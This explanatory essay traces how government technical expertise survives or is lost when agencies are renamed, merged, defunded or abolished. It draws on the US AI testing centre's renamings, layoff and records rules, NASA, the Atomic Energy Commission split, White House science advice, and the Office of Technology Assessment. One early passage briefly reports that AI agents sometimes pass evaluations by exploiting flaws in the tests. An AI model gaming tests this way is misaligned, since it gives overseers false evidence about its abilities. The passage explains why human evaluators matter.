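# What happens to government technical expertise when agencies are abolished or renamed

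## What government expertise consists of and how agencies end

Government technical expertise is a public body's ability to answer technical questions itself, such as whether a mine roof will hold, whether a building material burns, or how an AI model could help someone write malware. Governments mostly keep this ability in specialised agencies, laboratories and offices. They also close, merge, move, sell and rename those bodies, often for reasons that have little to do with their work, such as a budget deal or a change of minister. What happens to the expertise afterwards varies widely. Some laboratories have changed owner with hardly a pause in their work. At least one American office has legally existed for three decades with no employees.

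A small office in the US Department of Commerce that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities has had three names since 2023: the AI Safety Institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name fits a wider change in government vocabulary. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes a September executive order that requires every federal department to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". A new name may leave an office's staff and work unchanged, or it may distract from the loss of half the staff, and outsiders can't tell which from the name alone.

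### People, methods, records, and access

The people are the staff who can do the work, plus any outside experts the body can call on. AI evaluation means testing a model to find out what it can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold, and it depends on people more than the word "testing" suggests. An AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) sometimes passes a test by exploiting a flaw in it. The scoring software records a pass, so someone has to read the transcript to catch the problem. *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's official page from its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), features a research post on this kind of cheating.

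Methods are the procedures, software, test sets, equipment and review practices. NIST is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on the centre's draft *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. Uplift is the difference a model makes to what a person can do, for example how much better a novice performs a laboratory procedure with the model's help than without it. To measure it, a team has to decide who the novices are, what the comparison group may use and what counts as success. A team that no longer knows what was decided has to make those decisions again, and its new results may not be comparable with the old ones.

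Records are the reports, data, files and past results that others can find and use. In April 2026 the centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and later that year it assessed GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. A tester who has the files from both evaluations can begin to estimate how fast such models are improving, while a tester without them can only describe the model being tested.

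Access and authority cover the right or agreement to obtain information, the standing to be heard, and the freedom to publish. NIST says CAISI's mandate is to "establish voluntary agreements" with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. Such an agreement can let government testers examine a model before its public release. The mandate does not include the power to compel developers to hand anything over, so a company that signed an agreement could presumably stop cooperating.

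Some losses in the four parts are easier to repair than others. Skilled people can rewrite a lost procedure, given time, but they cannot grant themselves a new right of access. Even a full archive may be worth very little if no one is left who understands it.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." Tacit knowledge is know-how that people have not written down, and often cannot fully write down. *The TEA Set* (1974), by the sociologist Harry Collins, is the best-known demonstration. It studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of gas laser. No one Collins studied got the laser to work from written sources alone, and the builders who succeeded had spent time with people who already had a working one. The papers left out things that their authors did not know were important. AI evaluation also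 relies on tacit knowledge. When a model fails a task, an experienced tester often has a hunch about whether the model lacks the ability or the test setup is interfering, and the team uses that hunch to decide whether to report a reassuring result or spend another week on the setup.

Institutional memory is broader and includes everything an organisation can still recall and use from its past work, whether through people or records. Files preserve some of it, but a file helps only if somebody knows to look for it, and files often don't record why a team dropped an approach. An office can therefore keep every document it produced and still repeat a mistake from five years earlier because the only person who remembered it has left.

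### Eight ways to end or change an agency

Agencies usually end through a combination of the changes below. The right-hand column is inferred from how each change works, and particular cases can contradict it.

| Change | Who can order it | What it threatens first |
|---|---|---|
| Abolition: ending the body in law | The legislature, if a statute created the body; otherwise the president, minister or department head whose order it rests on | People |
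| Defunding: ending the money while the law stays in force | The legislature through the budget; in Britain also the minister who pays for the body | People |
| Transfer of function: moving a task to another body | The legislature, for duties that a statute assigns to a named body; otherwise the executive | Access and authority |
| Merger | As for a transfer | Methods |
| Privatisation | Ministers or department heads, usually with a statute behind them | Access and authority |
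| Relocation | The minister or department head, within the budget | People |
| Renaming | The executive, unless a statute fixes the name | Records |
| New mandate under the old name | Whoever sets the body's tasks | Methods |

An agency's legal basis matters most when someone wants to abolish it. American presidents could once reorganise agencies by submitting plans to Congress, but that power lapsed in 1984. Ending an agency that has its own statute now takes another statute. If a cabinet secretary set up an office by memo, the next secretary can close it the same way. CAISSI is such an office, so some members of Congress want to write it into statute to prevent the executive from abolishing it alone. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) covers one such bill, from Representative Jay Obernolte, which a House committee approved in June. Similarly,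 many British public bodies exist under their own Acts, but an "executive agency" is legally part of a department, and ministers can close it without asking Parliament.

A legislature can still defund an agency established by statute. The agency's legal powers remain, but it has no paid staff to use them. In principle, a later legislature could revive it with one line in a budget. The revived agency would have its old name and authority but would need to find staff again.

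Relocation can also drive out staff, but more selectively. The order to move is lawful and the jobs continue, but staff tend to decline if they have a partner's career to consider, children at school or a good outside offer, which specialists often get.

In a transfer, the staff may move together and keep working in the same laboratories. But the new parent body has its own legal powers, interests and views on what should be made public, and an agreement that a company signed with one office does not automatically bind it to another. Privatisation makes these problems worse, because a private owner has customers, and a customer who pays for a test may want a say in who reads the result. When agencies merge, they tend to lose methods, because two sets of procedures have to become one and the smaller agency's is usually dropped.

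Renaming an agency without changing anything else damages its records, mostly in mundane ways such as broken links, searches that miss documents, and a series of reports that seems to stop. The renamed centre's own page lists its GLM-5.2 assessment under the old acronym. NIST numbered earlier guidance on AI evaluation NIST AI 800-3 and 800-4, while the uplift draft is SP 2400-801. An expert will cope with these inconsistencies, but a congressional aide in 2031 may not.

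The hardest change to see from outside is a new mandate under an old name. The agency keeps its staff, budget and letterhead but works on different questions. It stops using the tests that answered the old ones, and unused test software stops working surprisingly soon.

### Who keeps a job when a US agency shrinks

When positions disappear, federal agencies lay off staff through a procedure called a reduction in force (RIF). The rules for RIFs changed on 2 September 2026. Scott Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), explains the new rules to agency heads in *Final Regulations on Reduction in Force* (Kupor, 2026). OPM writes the rules for the civil service.

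An agency starts a layoff by defining a competitive area, typically a unit on its organisation chart. Within that area, it groups interchangeable jobs and ranks the people who hold them. Each employee's last three performance ratings become points: 7 for the top rating, 5 for the next, 3 for "fully successful" and 0 for anything lower. Veterans receive 3 extra points, or 5 if they have a service-connected disability of 30 percent or more. The employee with the lowest total leaves first. Tenure status and length of service only break ties.

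Kupor gives an example with six imaginary employees. One of them, Owens, has served since 2016 and has ratings worth 17 points, the second-longest service and second-best ratings in the group. Taylor and Nguyen started in 2023 and have ratings worth 13 and 15 points. Veterans' preference raises both of their totals to 18, so they rank above Owens, who is laid off.

Under the older rules, Owens would have ranked above them both. Agencies then put tenure and length of service ahead of ratings, according to *OPM Finalizes Rules Broadening Reduction in Force Authority* by NADO, an association of regional development organisations. Recent hires therefore traditionally went first. Congress first protected veterans in layoffs in 1876, and since 1944 it has required "due effect" for tenure, veterans' preference, length of service and performance, according to a comment to OPM from the advocacy group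 Democracy Forward. OPM changed the weights given to these four factors, but the statute has not changed. When OPM (2026) proposed the rule in March, it described the result as more "streamlined, efficient, and merit-based".

It is unclear which ranking preserves more expertise. In a field as young as AI evaluation, seniority is a poor guide to skill, and ranking by performance ratings could save a brilliant newcomer who would have lost their job under the old rules. Where the work depends on institutional memory, the old rules preserved expertise better, though not by design. Neither ranking accounts for knowledge that only one employee has. A discretionary exception partly addresses this by letting an agency keep a lower-ranked employee whose duties nobody else could take over within 90 days without undue interruption. A manager who understands tacit knowledge could use this exception to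 retain much of it, but only if the manager still works at the agency.

In a reduction in force (RIF), people on probation or on appointments of a year or less are not ranked against other employees. An agency can dismiss them with a written notice. It can also keep them while dismissing ranked staff, but they are the easiest to remove. Employees on longer fixed terms have somewhat more protection, because they are generally ranked once they finish a trial period. Even then, staff hired outside the ordinary competitive process, as specialists often are, have no automatic right to take a lower-ranked colleague's job. New technical offices are full of people in these categories, and an office that opened in 2023 has nobody with long service in it.

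Probationary employees are also vulnerable to dismissal outside a reduction in force (RIF). Law360's *25K Workers 'Out Of Luck'* covers the litigation over the government's dismissal of about 25,000 of them early in 2025. A district court found that OPM had fired them wrongfully, and the government appealed.

Agencies also do not rank staff when they eliminate every position in a competitive area within 180 days, and they offer nobody a colleague's job. A small, clearly separate unit can form a competitive area by itself, so a testing centre's separateness can make it easy to close as a whole. Staff still generally get 60 days' notice. Agencies also need OPM's approval for any competitive area they create or redraw in the 90 days before the notices go out, and they may not draw areas to target individuals.

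Employees who think the agency broke the rules now appeal to OPM itself. *OPM finalizes rules expanding its power over RIFs, employee appeals* (Wagner, 2026) reports that several kinds of appeal moved there from the Merit Systems Protection Board, a separate body. NADO adds that employees can no longer take OPM's final decision to the federal appeals court.

### When the work moves: American staff and files

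Staff are better protected when their work moves to another agency. Under the transfer-of-function rules, an employee who spends at least half their time on the work generally moves with it, with tenure intact, before any related layoff. The agency giving up the work must send the employee a letter explaining the choice and allow 30 days for an answer. According to Kupor's guidance, this right has two large exceptions. It does not apply if the receiving agency already does virtually identical work. Since September 2026, it also does not apply to moves within a single agency, which are much more common.

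Under the guidance, an agency that changes only office names or reporting lines need only document this and confirm that nobody loses a position. New goals or priorities for a unit also do not ordinarily count as a material change to its competitive area. A testing office could therefore get a new name, a new boss and a new purpose without triggering any of the staff protections.

The Federal Records Act requires agency heads to create and preserve records of what their agencies do. William Fischer, writing as acting chief records officer at the National Archives (NARA), restated this duty for reorganising agencies in *Memorandum to Federal Records Management Contacts* (2025). As long as any part of an agency exists, that part is the legal custodian, and for every function that stops, the agency must identify a successor to look after the records and answer requests for them. NARA also publishes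 practical guides, gathered in *Records Management Resources for Agencies Undergoing Reorganizations or Other Major Changes*. NARA's *Abridged Checklist to Support Agencies Undergoing Reorganizations or Other Major Changes* (2025) advises giving the job to a person "who can perform these functions", which may be impossible if everyone able to do so has already left.

If another agency takes over the function, it may also take the records, and under the Code of Federal Regulations any restrictions that a statute or executive order placed on them still apply. If no agency takes over the function, NARA may take the records early, as its *Email and Electronic Messages Transfer Checklist and Instructions* (2025) provides for the permanent email of senior officials.

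These measures keep the records in custody but don't ensure that they remain usable. Under another NARA checklist, closing agencies search file shares, cloud storage, removable media and staff desks, which shows how scattered the material is. An AI test set is partly a working system that depends on particular software versions, paid cloud accounts and passwords, so an archive can hold all its files and still be unable to run it.

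### The British rules

British ministers can rearrange departments quickly. The Ministers of the Crown Act 1975 lets the government move functions from one minister to another by a transfer of functions order, which the monarch approves on ministers' advice. The order can also transfer property, contracts and liabilities. Dissolving a whole department this way requires the agreement of both Houses of Parliament. Because the Act deals with ministers' functions, changing a body that has its own statute requires separate legislation.

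Staff protection rests on the Transfer of Undertakings (Protection of Employment) Regulations 2006 (TUPE). When TUPE applies, employees' contracts pass to the new employer "without any change to terms and conditions", according to the Social Partnership Forum, which brings together NHS employers and unions, and their service counts as unbroken. *What a TUPE transfer is*, from the public employment advice service Acas, says that TUPE covers moves from the public sector to a private company and from one public authority to another. It does not cover moves within the Civil Service, where the employer stays the same. The Local Government Association reads TUPE more narrowly, saying that reorganising a public administrative authority, or passing administrative functions between such authorities, is not a TUPE transfer.

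The Cabinet Office's *Staff Transfers in the Public Sector* (2000), known as COSOP, is a statement of practice under which such moves should follow TUPE's principles anyway. In the revised version, the Cabinet Office expects staff to transfer "unless there are genuinely exceptional reasons not to do so". This is wider than the American transfer right, which depends on the half-time test and applies only when work passes from one agency to another. But COSOP is only policy, so ministers can rewrite it without Parliament.

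Acas warns that TUPE is less likely to apply if the work is split at random among several new providers. Splitting a laboratory can therefore weaken its staff's claim to follow the work, as well as separating people who relied on each other's know-how. TUPE protects the terms of a job, but staff can still choose to leave.

The Public Records Act 1958 requires departments and listed public bodies to select the records worth keeping permanently and transfer them to the National Archives in London, now by the time they are 20 years old. When the government sells a laboratory, files from before the sale remain public records, but files the new owner creates generally are not. The public record of a long-running series of tests can therefore stop at the date of sale.

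### Judging a renaming

The "super intelligence" order is almost purely a renaming, and its wording alone would not eliminate any testers' jobs. Inside the Suits, a small site that tracks official promises, reports in *The government stops saying AI* (2026) that the order uses the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence for its new term and leaves earlier documents unchanged. *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes the same pattern in that department's instructions, which change emails, speeches, websites and job titles but not legal language or historical records.

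Whether an agency has changed along with its name is a matter of six plain facts.

- Did the staff change? Headcount can mislead here, because an office that loses five evaluators and hires five press officers has the same headcount.
- Did the budget change, and does the money still pay for testing?
- Did the legal basis change? An office that gains a statute with its new name is safer than before, whatever one thinks of the name.
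- Did the reporting line change? At CAISSI this is a real issue: Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a plan to move three of its senior officials.
- Did test access change? The agreements with developers are the place to look, including whether they name the old office and whether the companies still honour them.
- Did the right to publish change? Outsiders can check this one most easily, from the date of the last report, and CAISSI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), has stopped publishing its research.

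## 1958 to 1976: Laboratories transferred whole and science advisers dismissed

The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA) had studied flight for the US government since 1915. It ceased to exist at midnight on 30 September 1958, and the next morning its employees went to their usual offices and wind tunnels as staff of the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA). By NASA's count, 8,000 people transferred, along with a yearly budget of $100 million, three research laboratories (Langley in Virginia, Ames in California and Lewis in Ohio) and two small test sites. Officials had spent at least eight months preparing for the change. NACA's head, Hugh Dryden, became deputy to NASA's first administrator, T. Keith Glennan, who had made this a condition of taking the job, according to Popular Science's *A 1958 Birthday Greeting to NASA from its First Administrator*.

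The agency lost almost nothing when NACA became NASA, but its new mandate gradually displaced some of the old work. A laboratory can fall behind in a subject this way even if it keeps all its staff. NACA had tested wings and engines and published the results for the armed forces and aircraft makers, whereas NASA had to launch spacecraft. It took over parts of the Army's missile organisation within three months, and its engineers came to spend much of their time supervising contractors. NASA's *Evolution of an Agency* describes how the Lewis laboratory repainted its hangar roof to mark the change and began a major expansion for spaceflight. Lewis had made its name with aircraft engines, but it largely set that work aside until the mid-1960s.

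NASA makes transfers look better at keeping specialists than they usually are, because its budget was about to grow enormously and specialists seldom resign from an agency that is hiring.

### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission built nuclear weapons, promoted nuclear power and licensed private companies' reactors. Critics objected that the same body promoted reactors and judged their safety. The budget office called separating the two roles "a reform long sought by many groups" in a memo to President Gerald Ford, in the White House's file on *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974). The U.S. Congress' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* abolished the Commission and gave its licensing work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Nearly everything else went to a new Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA). Both opened on 19 January 1975. The budget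 office expected ERDA to have 7,124 employees and the NRC about 1,900.

Those figures leave out most of the scientists. The Commission owned the national laboratories but paid universities and companies to run them. The University of California ran Los Alamos, for example, and Union Carbide ran Oak Ridge. A physicist at Los Alamos was a university employee before the split and remained one afterwards. The Act kept existing contracts in force, so the main change for the laboratories was the name of the agency on the contract. Federal staff did change employer, and Congress transferred their records, property and funds with them. For one year, no permanent employee could lose their job, grade or pay because of the transfer.

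The disruption fell mostly on headquarters. ERDA also took in coal research from the Interior Department, solar and geothermal projects from the National Science Foundation (NSF), and work on car engines from the Environmental Protection Agency. Buck (1982), in *A History of the Energy Research and Development Administration*, says that getting these programs to work together took more than a year. ERDA's first head, Robert Seamans, set up in downtown Washington, 25 miles from the old Commission's offices, perhaps to show that ERDA was not the Commission under another name. In October 1977 the government merged ERDA into the new Department of Energy, which gave the laboratories their third federal owner in three years. Wellock and Boyle (2025), in *Atomic Fission*, follow both halves of the old Commission into the early 1980s, when the NRC and the Energy Department survived attempts to dismantle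 them.

Under contracting, much of the knowledge belongs to people the government does not employ, so the government needs enough experts of its own to judge what the contractor tells it. Contracting also does not protect that knowledge if Congress cuts the money.

The split gave ERDA the laboratories, so the NRC, as regulator, would often have to ask a body that was developing reactors for research on whether reactors were safe. The U.S. Congress anticipated this and gave the NRC a research office and some of the old Commission's research staff to check safety claims independently. It also ordered ERDA and every other federal agency to supply research when the NRC needed it, at the NRC's expense, and to provide information and "physical access" to their facilities. Few reorganisation laws deal so directly with the access that technical experts need.

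### How the president's science advisers worked

Scientists in the White House helped create NASA, but their own organisation fared much worse. Until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, the White House's only independent scientific advice came from a low-profile committee in an office that managed defence production, according to a 1970s account in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. Within a month of the launch, President Eisenhower moved the committee into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) and appointed a full-time science adviser. In 1962 President Kennedy turned the adviser's staff into the Office of Science and Technology (OST).

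PSAC's members were outside scientists who kept their regular jobs and came to Washington for a few days at a time. Their specialist panels drew in several hundred more, according to *Advice and Dissent* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974), a study of scientists in politics. OST supplied the permanent staff, about two dozen professionals by 1973. PSAC and OST existed to give the president and the budget office a second opinion. An agency that wants to build something tends to be optimistic about it, and PSAC could send people from outside the agency to review the design.

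The president's science adviser also headed OST. The adviser could decline to answer questions from Congress as a personal aide to the president, but not as head of an office that Congress funded. In his memoir *In War and Peace*, Stever (2002), an engineer who ran the NSF from 1972, calls this structure "chimerical" but says it worked.

The President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) worked best under Eisenhower. Its physicists knew each other from wartime weapons laboratories and had almost no rivals in the White House on defence. Stever dates the decline from Kennedy's presidency, when a larger National Security Council staff took over defence. The science adviser became responsible for pollution, food and later energy, where technical analysis could resolve fewer of the disagreements.

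### Missile defence and the supersonic transport

In early 1969 President Nixon asked Congress to fund Safeguard, a system for shooting down incoming nuclear missiles. He made it known that he relied on the Defense Department, not PSAC, for technical judgements. Former science advisers and PSAC members then testified before Congress, one after another, criticising the plan. One senator could not find any former presidential science adviser who supported it.

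The Pentagon's research director, John Foster, said an advisory panel had concluded that the equipment could do what the department wanted. The physicist Sidney Drell, who sat on the panel, objected that Foster was crediting it with recommendations it had not made, as Primack and von Hippel recount.

The second dispute concerned the supersonic transport, a proposed American rival to Concorde that the government was largely paying to develop. The aircraft industry, the aviation agencies and the Air Force backed it, fearing that Soviet or Anglo-French planes would take the market. Primack and von Hippel quote an early assessment that found "no economic justification" for it. In 1969 Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist and PSAC member, led a review for OST that advised the government to drop the project. The White House kept the report secret and continued to request money for it.

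Garwin testified against the supersonic transport in 1970. He spoke as a private citizen, relied on public information and did not reveal what the review had said. He told Congress that one of these planes would make as much noise on takeoff as fifty jumbo jets. Congress ended the funding in March 1971 after a series of close votes. The review's report was released that summer after a lawsuit, *Soucie v. David*. In that case, an appeals court held that the Office of Science and Technology, the formal office Kennedy had given the science advisory staff, was an agency with functions of its own, which made its records subject to the Freedom of Information Act.

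The quarrel was about whom a presidential adviser works for. A president has good reason to stop confiding in advisers who can fight a decision in public after losing the argument in private. But if advisers have to keep quiet, officials can falsely claim that secret advice supports them, which is close to what Drell accused Foster of doing. Garwin's compromise was to keep the document confidential and speak freely about its subject. This was defensible, though the White House understandably didn't think much of it. Congress, which had been using the president's scientists as witnesses, founded its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1972.

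### The 1973 handover

Nixon abolished PSAC first. Its last meeting, in the autumn of 1972, was supposed to be about how to improve relations with the president. Stever arrived late and met the physicist Luis Alvarez coming out. "We've been fired," Alvarez said. No statute protected PSAC, so Nixon could end it without asking anyone.

OST had a firmer legal basis. Kennedy had created it with a reorganisation plan, which took effect unless Congress rejected it in time, and Nixon abolished it the same way. The White House's *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1973*, sent to Congress on 26 January, also abolished a space council and an emergency planning office. It gave OST's functions to the director of the NSF, which mainly funds university research, and let the budget director decide which staff, records and money would follow. Congress had 60 days to object. The catalogue entry for the House Government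 Operations Committee's *Reorganization plan no. 1 of 1973* records a subcommittee hearing in February, but the plan took effect on 1 July. Stever, who was about to take over the work, was close to shock at how little Congress said. One congressman told him that he guessed the president could organise his White House "any way he wants."

The official explanation was that OST had done its job so well that it was no longer needed. William Baker, the president of Bell Telephone Laboratories and a Nixon supporter, said that the agencies had acquired enough scientific skill to coordinate their own research, according to Physics Today's *White House science advice rerouted through new channels* (1973). The Federation of American Scientists thought that Nixon was punishing PSAC for candour. Stever's account says that the public testimony played a large part in the decision, but also cites hostility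 dating back to President Johnson and the Vietnam War. A former PSAC member told Physics Today that the new system might work better, because the NSF director would report through George Shultz, the treasury secretary, who had more influence over civilian research than the old adviser did.

Baker also said that experienced OST staff would move to the NSF, but few did. Stever tried to recruit several of them and had "not much luck". Many were bitter, and others saw the move from the White House to the foundation as a step down. The NSF therefore took on the functions without most of the people who knew how to perform them. Stever had to build a science policy office inside the NSF, headed by a naval officer brought back from London.

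Stever could still do useful work under the new arrangement. He ran scientific exchanges with the Soviet Union, which mattered to Nixon's diplomacy, and created an energy office that studied the country's energy supply and demand as a single system. After he pressed the budget office, it released an OST report on chemicals and health that the White House had feared would hurt the economy.

It was much weaker as a check on other agencies. The plan had moved OST's defence work to the National Security Council and the Pentagon, and its budget reviews to the budget office. After scientists complained, the administration formally named Stever science adviser in July 1973 and promised him direct access to the president and a role in classified matters. He still had no PSAC, which the White House strongly disliked, and so no standing group of outsiders to examine a weapon or an aircraft. He also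 ran a foundation whose budget competed with those of other agencies, which probably made it harder for him to be seen as a neutral judge of their programmes.

In August 1974 Philip Handler, president of the National Academy of Sciences, wrote to Ford's counsel that most people who had studied the arrangements considered them insufficient. The letter is in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. Stever was less pessimistic. He thought the research budget would have suffered wherever in the government he worked, and he was glad that science was out of the White House during Watergate.

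### What the 1976 Act protected

Within days of taking office in August 1974, Ford told Stever that he wanted a science office back in the White House, this time created by statute so that a later president could not dismiss it. Passing the law took almost two years. The Senate first passed a bill from Edward Kennedy for a three-member council. In late 1975 Kennedy proposed letting the science office set funding levels for federal research and making the president explain any departure from them. Ford's officials objected that this would pre-empt the president, and Kennedy eventually modified the bill.

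Ford signed the National Science and Technology Policy, Organization, and Priorities Act on 11 May 1976. It created the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), whose director needs Senate confirmation and answers to Congress. It also repealed the 1973 transfer to the NSF, according to a note in the U.S. Code (2010). PSAC did not return. Stever had asked Ford, then vice president, for a similar body, but Ford knew how PSAC had ended and refused. The Act instead provided for a President's Committee on Science and Technology, whose first task was to survey federal science as a whole.

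Soon after the statute passed, President Jimmy Carter used the White House's *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1977* to move several of OSTP's statutory duties to the director of the NSF. Nixon had given OST's duties to the same official. The plan, as printed in the Federal Register (1977), also abolished the President's Committee and two coordinating bodies, all three created by Congress the year before. OSTP survived, and it has been safer since presidents lost the power to submit such plans.

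Even so, the contrast with 1973 is smaller than Ford hoped. OST had also existed in law, and Congress had 60 days to block its abolition. Legal protection lets lawmakers object, but it does little if they believe the president should decide how to organize his own staff.

Some of those closest to the restoration doubted that a law could do much. Vice President Nelson Rockefeller, who pushed for the new office, wrote that OST had lost effectiveness as its loyalty to scientists grew. Stever warned Ford's officials that Congress might produce "another mandated organization which may or may not have functional effectiveness." On this view, a law cannot make a president listen to advisers he does not trust, and forcing them on him only creates an office nobody consults. Nixon's conduct supports this view, because he was already disregarding PSAC on missile defence in 1969, when the adviser, the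 committee and OST were all in place.

But the argument leaves out later presidents. Ford wanted scientific advice in 1974 but had to wait until August 1976 for a working White House office, because Nixon had left him none to revive. An ignored office can at least keep some staff and files for the next president. OSTP carried on with a smaller staff when President Trump left its directorship empty for almost two years, from January 2017 until Kelvin Droegemeier took over in January 2019.

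## 1972 to 2026: The Office of Technology Assessment and its replacements

Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in October 1972 because many members were tired of relying on the president's experts. Most proposals for new technology came from executive agencies, and the witnesses who explained them usually worked for the agency that wanted the money. In a speech that year, Representative Chuck Mosher complained that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" (Congressional Research Service, *The Office of Technology Assessment*).

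Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, although some members thought that people Congress already employed could assess technology more cheaply. The General Accounting Office (GAO), renamed the Government Accountability Office in 2004, audits federal programmes, and the Congressional Research Service (CRS), part of the Library of Congress, answers members' questions. Congress accepted the argument in 1995, when it stopped funding OTA, but it never repealed the founding Act. The U.S. Code therefore still provides for the office, sets its director's pay grade and gives it a right to information from federal agencies, although OTA has had no staff since early 1996.

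### From a committee's request to a list of options

A technology assessment is a study of a technology's likely effects, good and bad, and of how lawmakers could respond. At OTA, it usually began with a request from a committee. Under the Act, the chair could ask alone or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member. In practice, most requests came from both of them, and often from several committees at once, according to OTA's last *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996).

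The request went to the Technology Assessment Board, which decided whether a study could go ahead. The board had six senators and six representatives, half from each party, so neither party could approve a study alone. The director also sat on the board but had no vote, and the chair alternated between the two houses.

A team of staff from different disciplines then took over. They hired contractors early, partly to help define the question, and assembled an advisory panel of outside experts and people with a stake in the answer. The staff wrote a draft, outside reviewers criticised it, and the board saw the result before release. By 1995 OTA was also adding internal critics, known in the office as "project kibitzers", who followed a study from start to finish. Most studies took one to two years.

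The finished report set out options, with the arguments for and against each, and left the choice to Congress. Jon Peha, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has explained that this appeals to many members because they don't want an expert to tell them what to do, but they do want a trustworthy account of their choices. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican who led OTA's board in the agency's last year, wrote in *In Memoriam* (1995) that OTA's staff were proud when both sides of a debate cited the same report, as happened over the North American Free Trade Agreement.

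From 1985 Congress capped OTA at 143 employees. More than half of the professional staff had doctorates, but no group of that size could cover nuclear waste, cancer screening and crop pests, so OTA got much of its knowledge from outsiders. At least several hundred served on its panels and in its workshops every year, and in some years as many as 1,500 did. OTA also had unusual access to government information. Federal agencies had to supply what it asked for, and its board could issue subpoenas by majority vote.

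### One report: lasers against missiles

In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to shield the United States from nuclear missiles. OTA hired Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became secretary of defense, to write about the most exotic part of it. *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (1984) was a background paper, narrower than a full assessment. It covered proposed weapons such as orbiting lasers and particle beams, which would have to destroy Soviet missiles in the few minutes while their engines were burning. Carter examined how well these weapons would have to perform and how the Soviet Union might defeat them. He concluded that a perfect or near-perfect defense was too remote a prospect to guide national policy.

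Experts from the SDI office and Los Alamos disputed the paper's technical accuracy. OTA's director, Jack Gibbons, chose three analysts to review it. They praised it and told him not to withdraw it. Michael Warner of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, replied that all three were already unsympathetic to missile defence. He accused part of OTA of trying to discredit SDI. But he thought OTA's quality controls were generally as careful as GAO's, and he most doubted studies that the board had neither requested nor reviewed.

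Warner had a point about procedure, since relying on a background paper by one hired author to assess the most disputed weapons programme of the decade invited criticism. But a fuller review would not have settled the quarrel. Physicists can check whether a laser is bright enough, but Carter's conclusion also depended on whether SDI should be judged as a near-perfect shield or a partial one, which is a political choice. A supporter could accept all of his physics and still want a partial defence.

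The paper did lasting damage to OTA's standing with Republicans. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms called OTA's work on SDI, or "Star Wars", "pernicious and distorted". Granger Morgan, an engineer who once worked at OTA, said this highly visible work helped get OTA into trouble (Duffany, 2025, *Bring back the OTA*).

A supporter of missile defence gave good evidence against Helms's view. In June 1995 Representative Curt Weldon, the Republican chair of the House subcommittee on military research, had just helped add $800 million to missile defence budgets. He told the House that much of the documentation for the increase had come from OTA's reports.

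### Was it slow, duplicative and biased?

The most common complaint about OTA, even among its supporters, was that it was slow. Robert Walker, who chaired the House Science Committee in 1995, later wrote that reports too often arrived well after Congress had decided. OTA's defenders answered that the staff gave briefings and wrote short memos before the final report was finished, and at the busiest times testified to committees more than once a week. The complaint is fair for a bill that moves in three months, but weaker for subjects that come back every few years. For example, OTA reissued its 1975 report on oil tanker safety in 1990, after the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

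The most influential argument against OTA in 1995 was that it duplicated other agencies' work. Representative Ron Packard, who wrote the House bill that ended OTA's funding, praised its "good, solid professionals" but said that GAO and CRS could do the same work. Several agencies did write about the same subjects. But Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican on OTA's board, pointed out that 4 percent of GAO's staff had doctorates, few of them in science or engineering, compared with 58 percent at OTA. GAO had relied on OTA for the scientific parts of its own studies. GAO's later record supported Grassley's argument, since it did not publish a technology assessment until seven years after OTA closed.

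Whether OTA was biased is harder to judge. The journalist Donald Lambro wrote in 1980 that its studies followed the interests and opinions of Senator Edward Kennedy, who sat on the board from its first meeting to its last. Peha later noted that one party had dominated Congress throughout OTA's existence, so the other was bound to suspect it. The balanced board could turn down a lopsided study, but it had little influence over which studies were requested. Requests came from committee chairs, who were mostly Democrats, so OTA could treat each question fairly and still spend most of its time on questions Democrats had asked.

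### The votes of 1995

Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994 and promised to shrink the government, starting with the legislative branch. In December the Senate Republicans voted to recommend closing OTA. It was a twentieth the size of GAO, so the saving was small, but it was a whole agency that Congress could close by itself. The leaders ended OTA's funding through the annual spending bill, bypassing the committees responsible for its statute. The statute probably survived because cutting off the money was enough to close the agency.

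Houghton and Vic Fazio, a California Democrat, tried to save OTA by moving it into the Library of Congress. The plan would have cut about 50 of OTA's 190 jobs and reduced its budget from $22 million to $15 million, but kept most of the analysts together. Houghton, a former businessman, told the House that he had been cutting costs all his life, but "never once did we cut the research."

House rules required the two men trying to save OTA to find the money within the bill. They took it from the Library of Congress, the only item getting an increase, and promised to restore it later. The Librarian, whose institution was meant to host OTA, apparently doubted that promise and advised members to vote no.

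The House voted three times within twelve hours. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's account, the amendment first won by a wide margin. A second vote, normally a formality, was then necessary, and this time the Republican leaders told their members to defeat it. With OTA one vote behind, the presiding member closed the vote while two of its supporters were running down the aisle. After an uproar and a recess, the leaders allowed a fresh vote the next day, and OTA won again. It had survived the House with a 25 percent cut. (CRS's history states that the amendment failed, but a Senate committee report quoted in the same history records that the House adopted it.)

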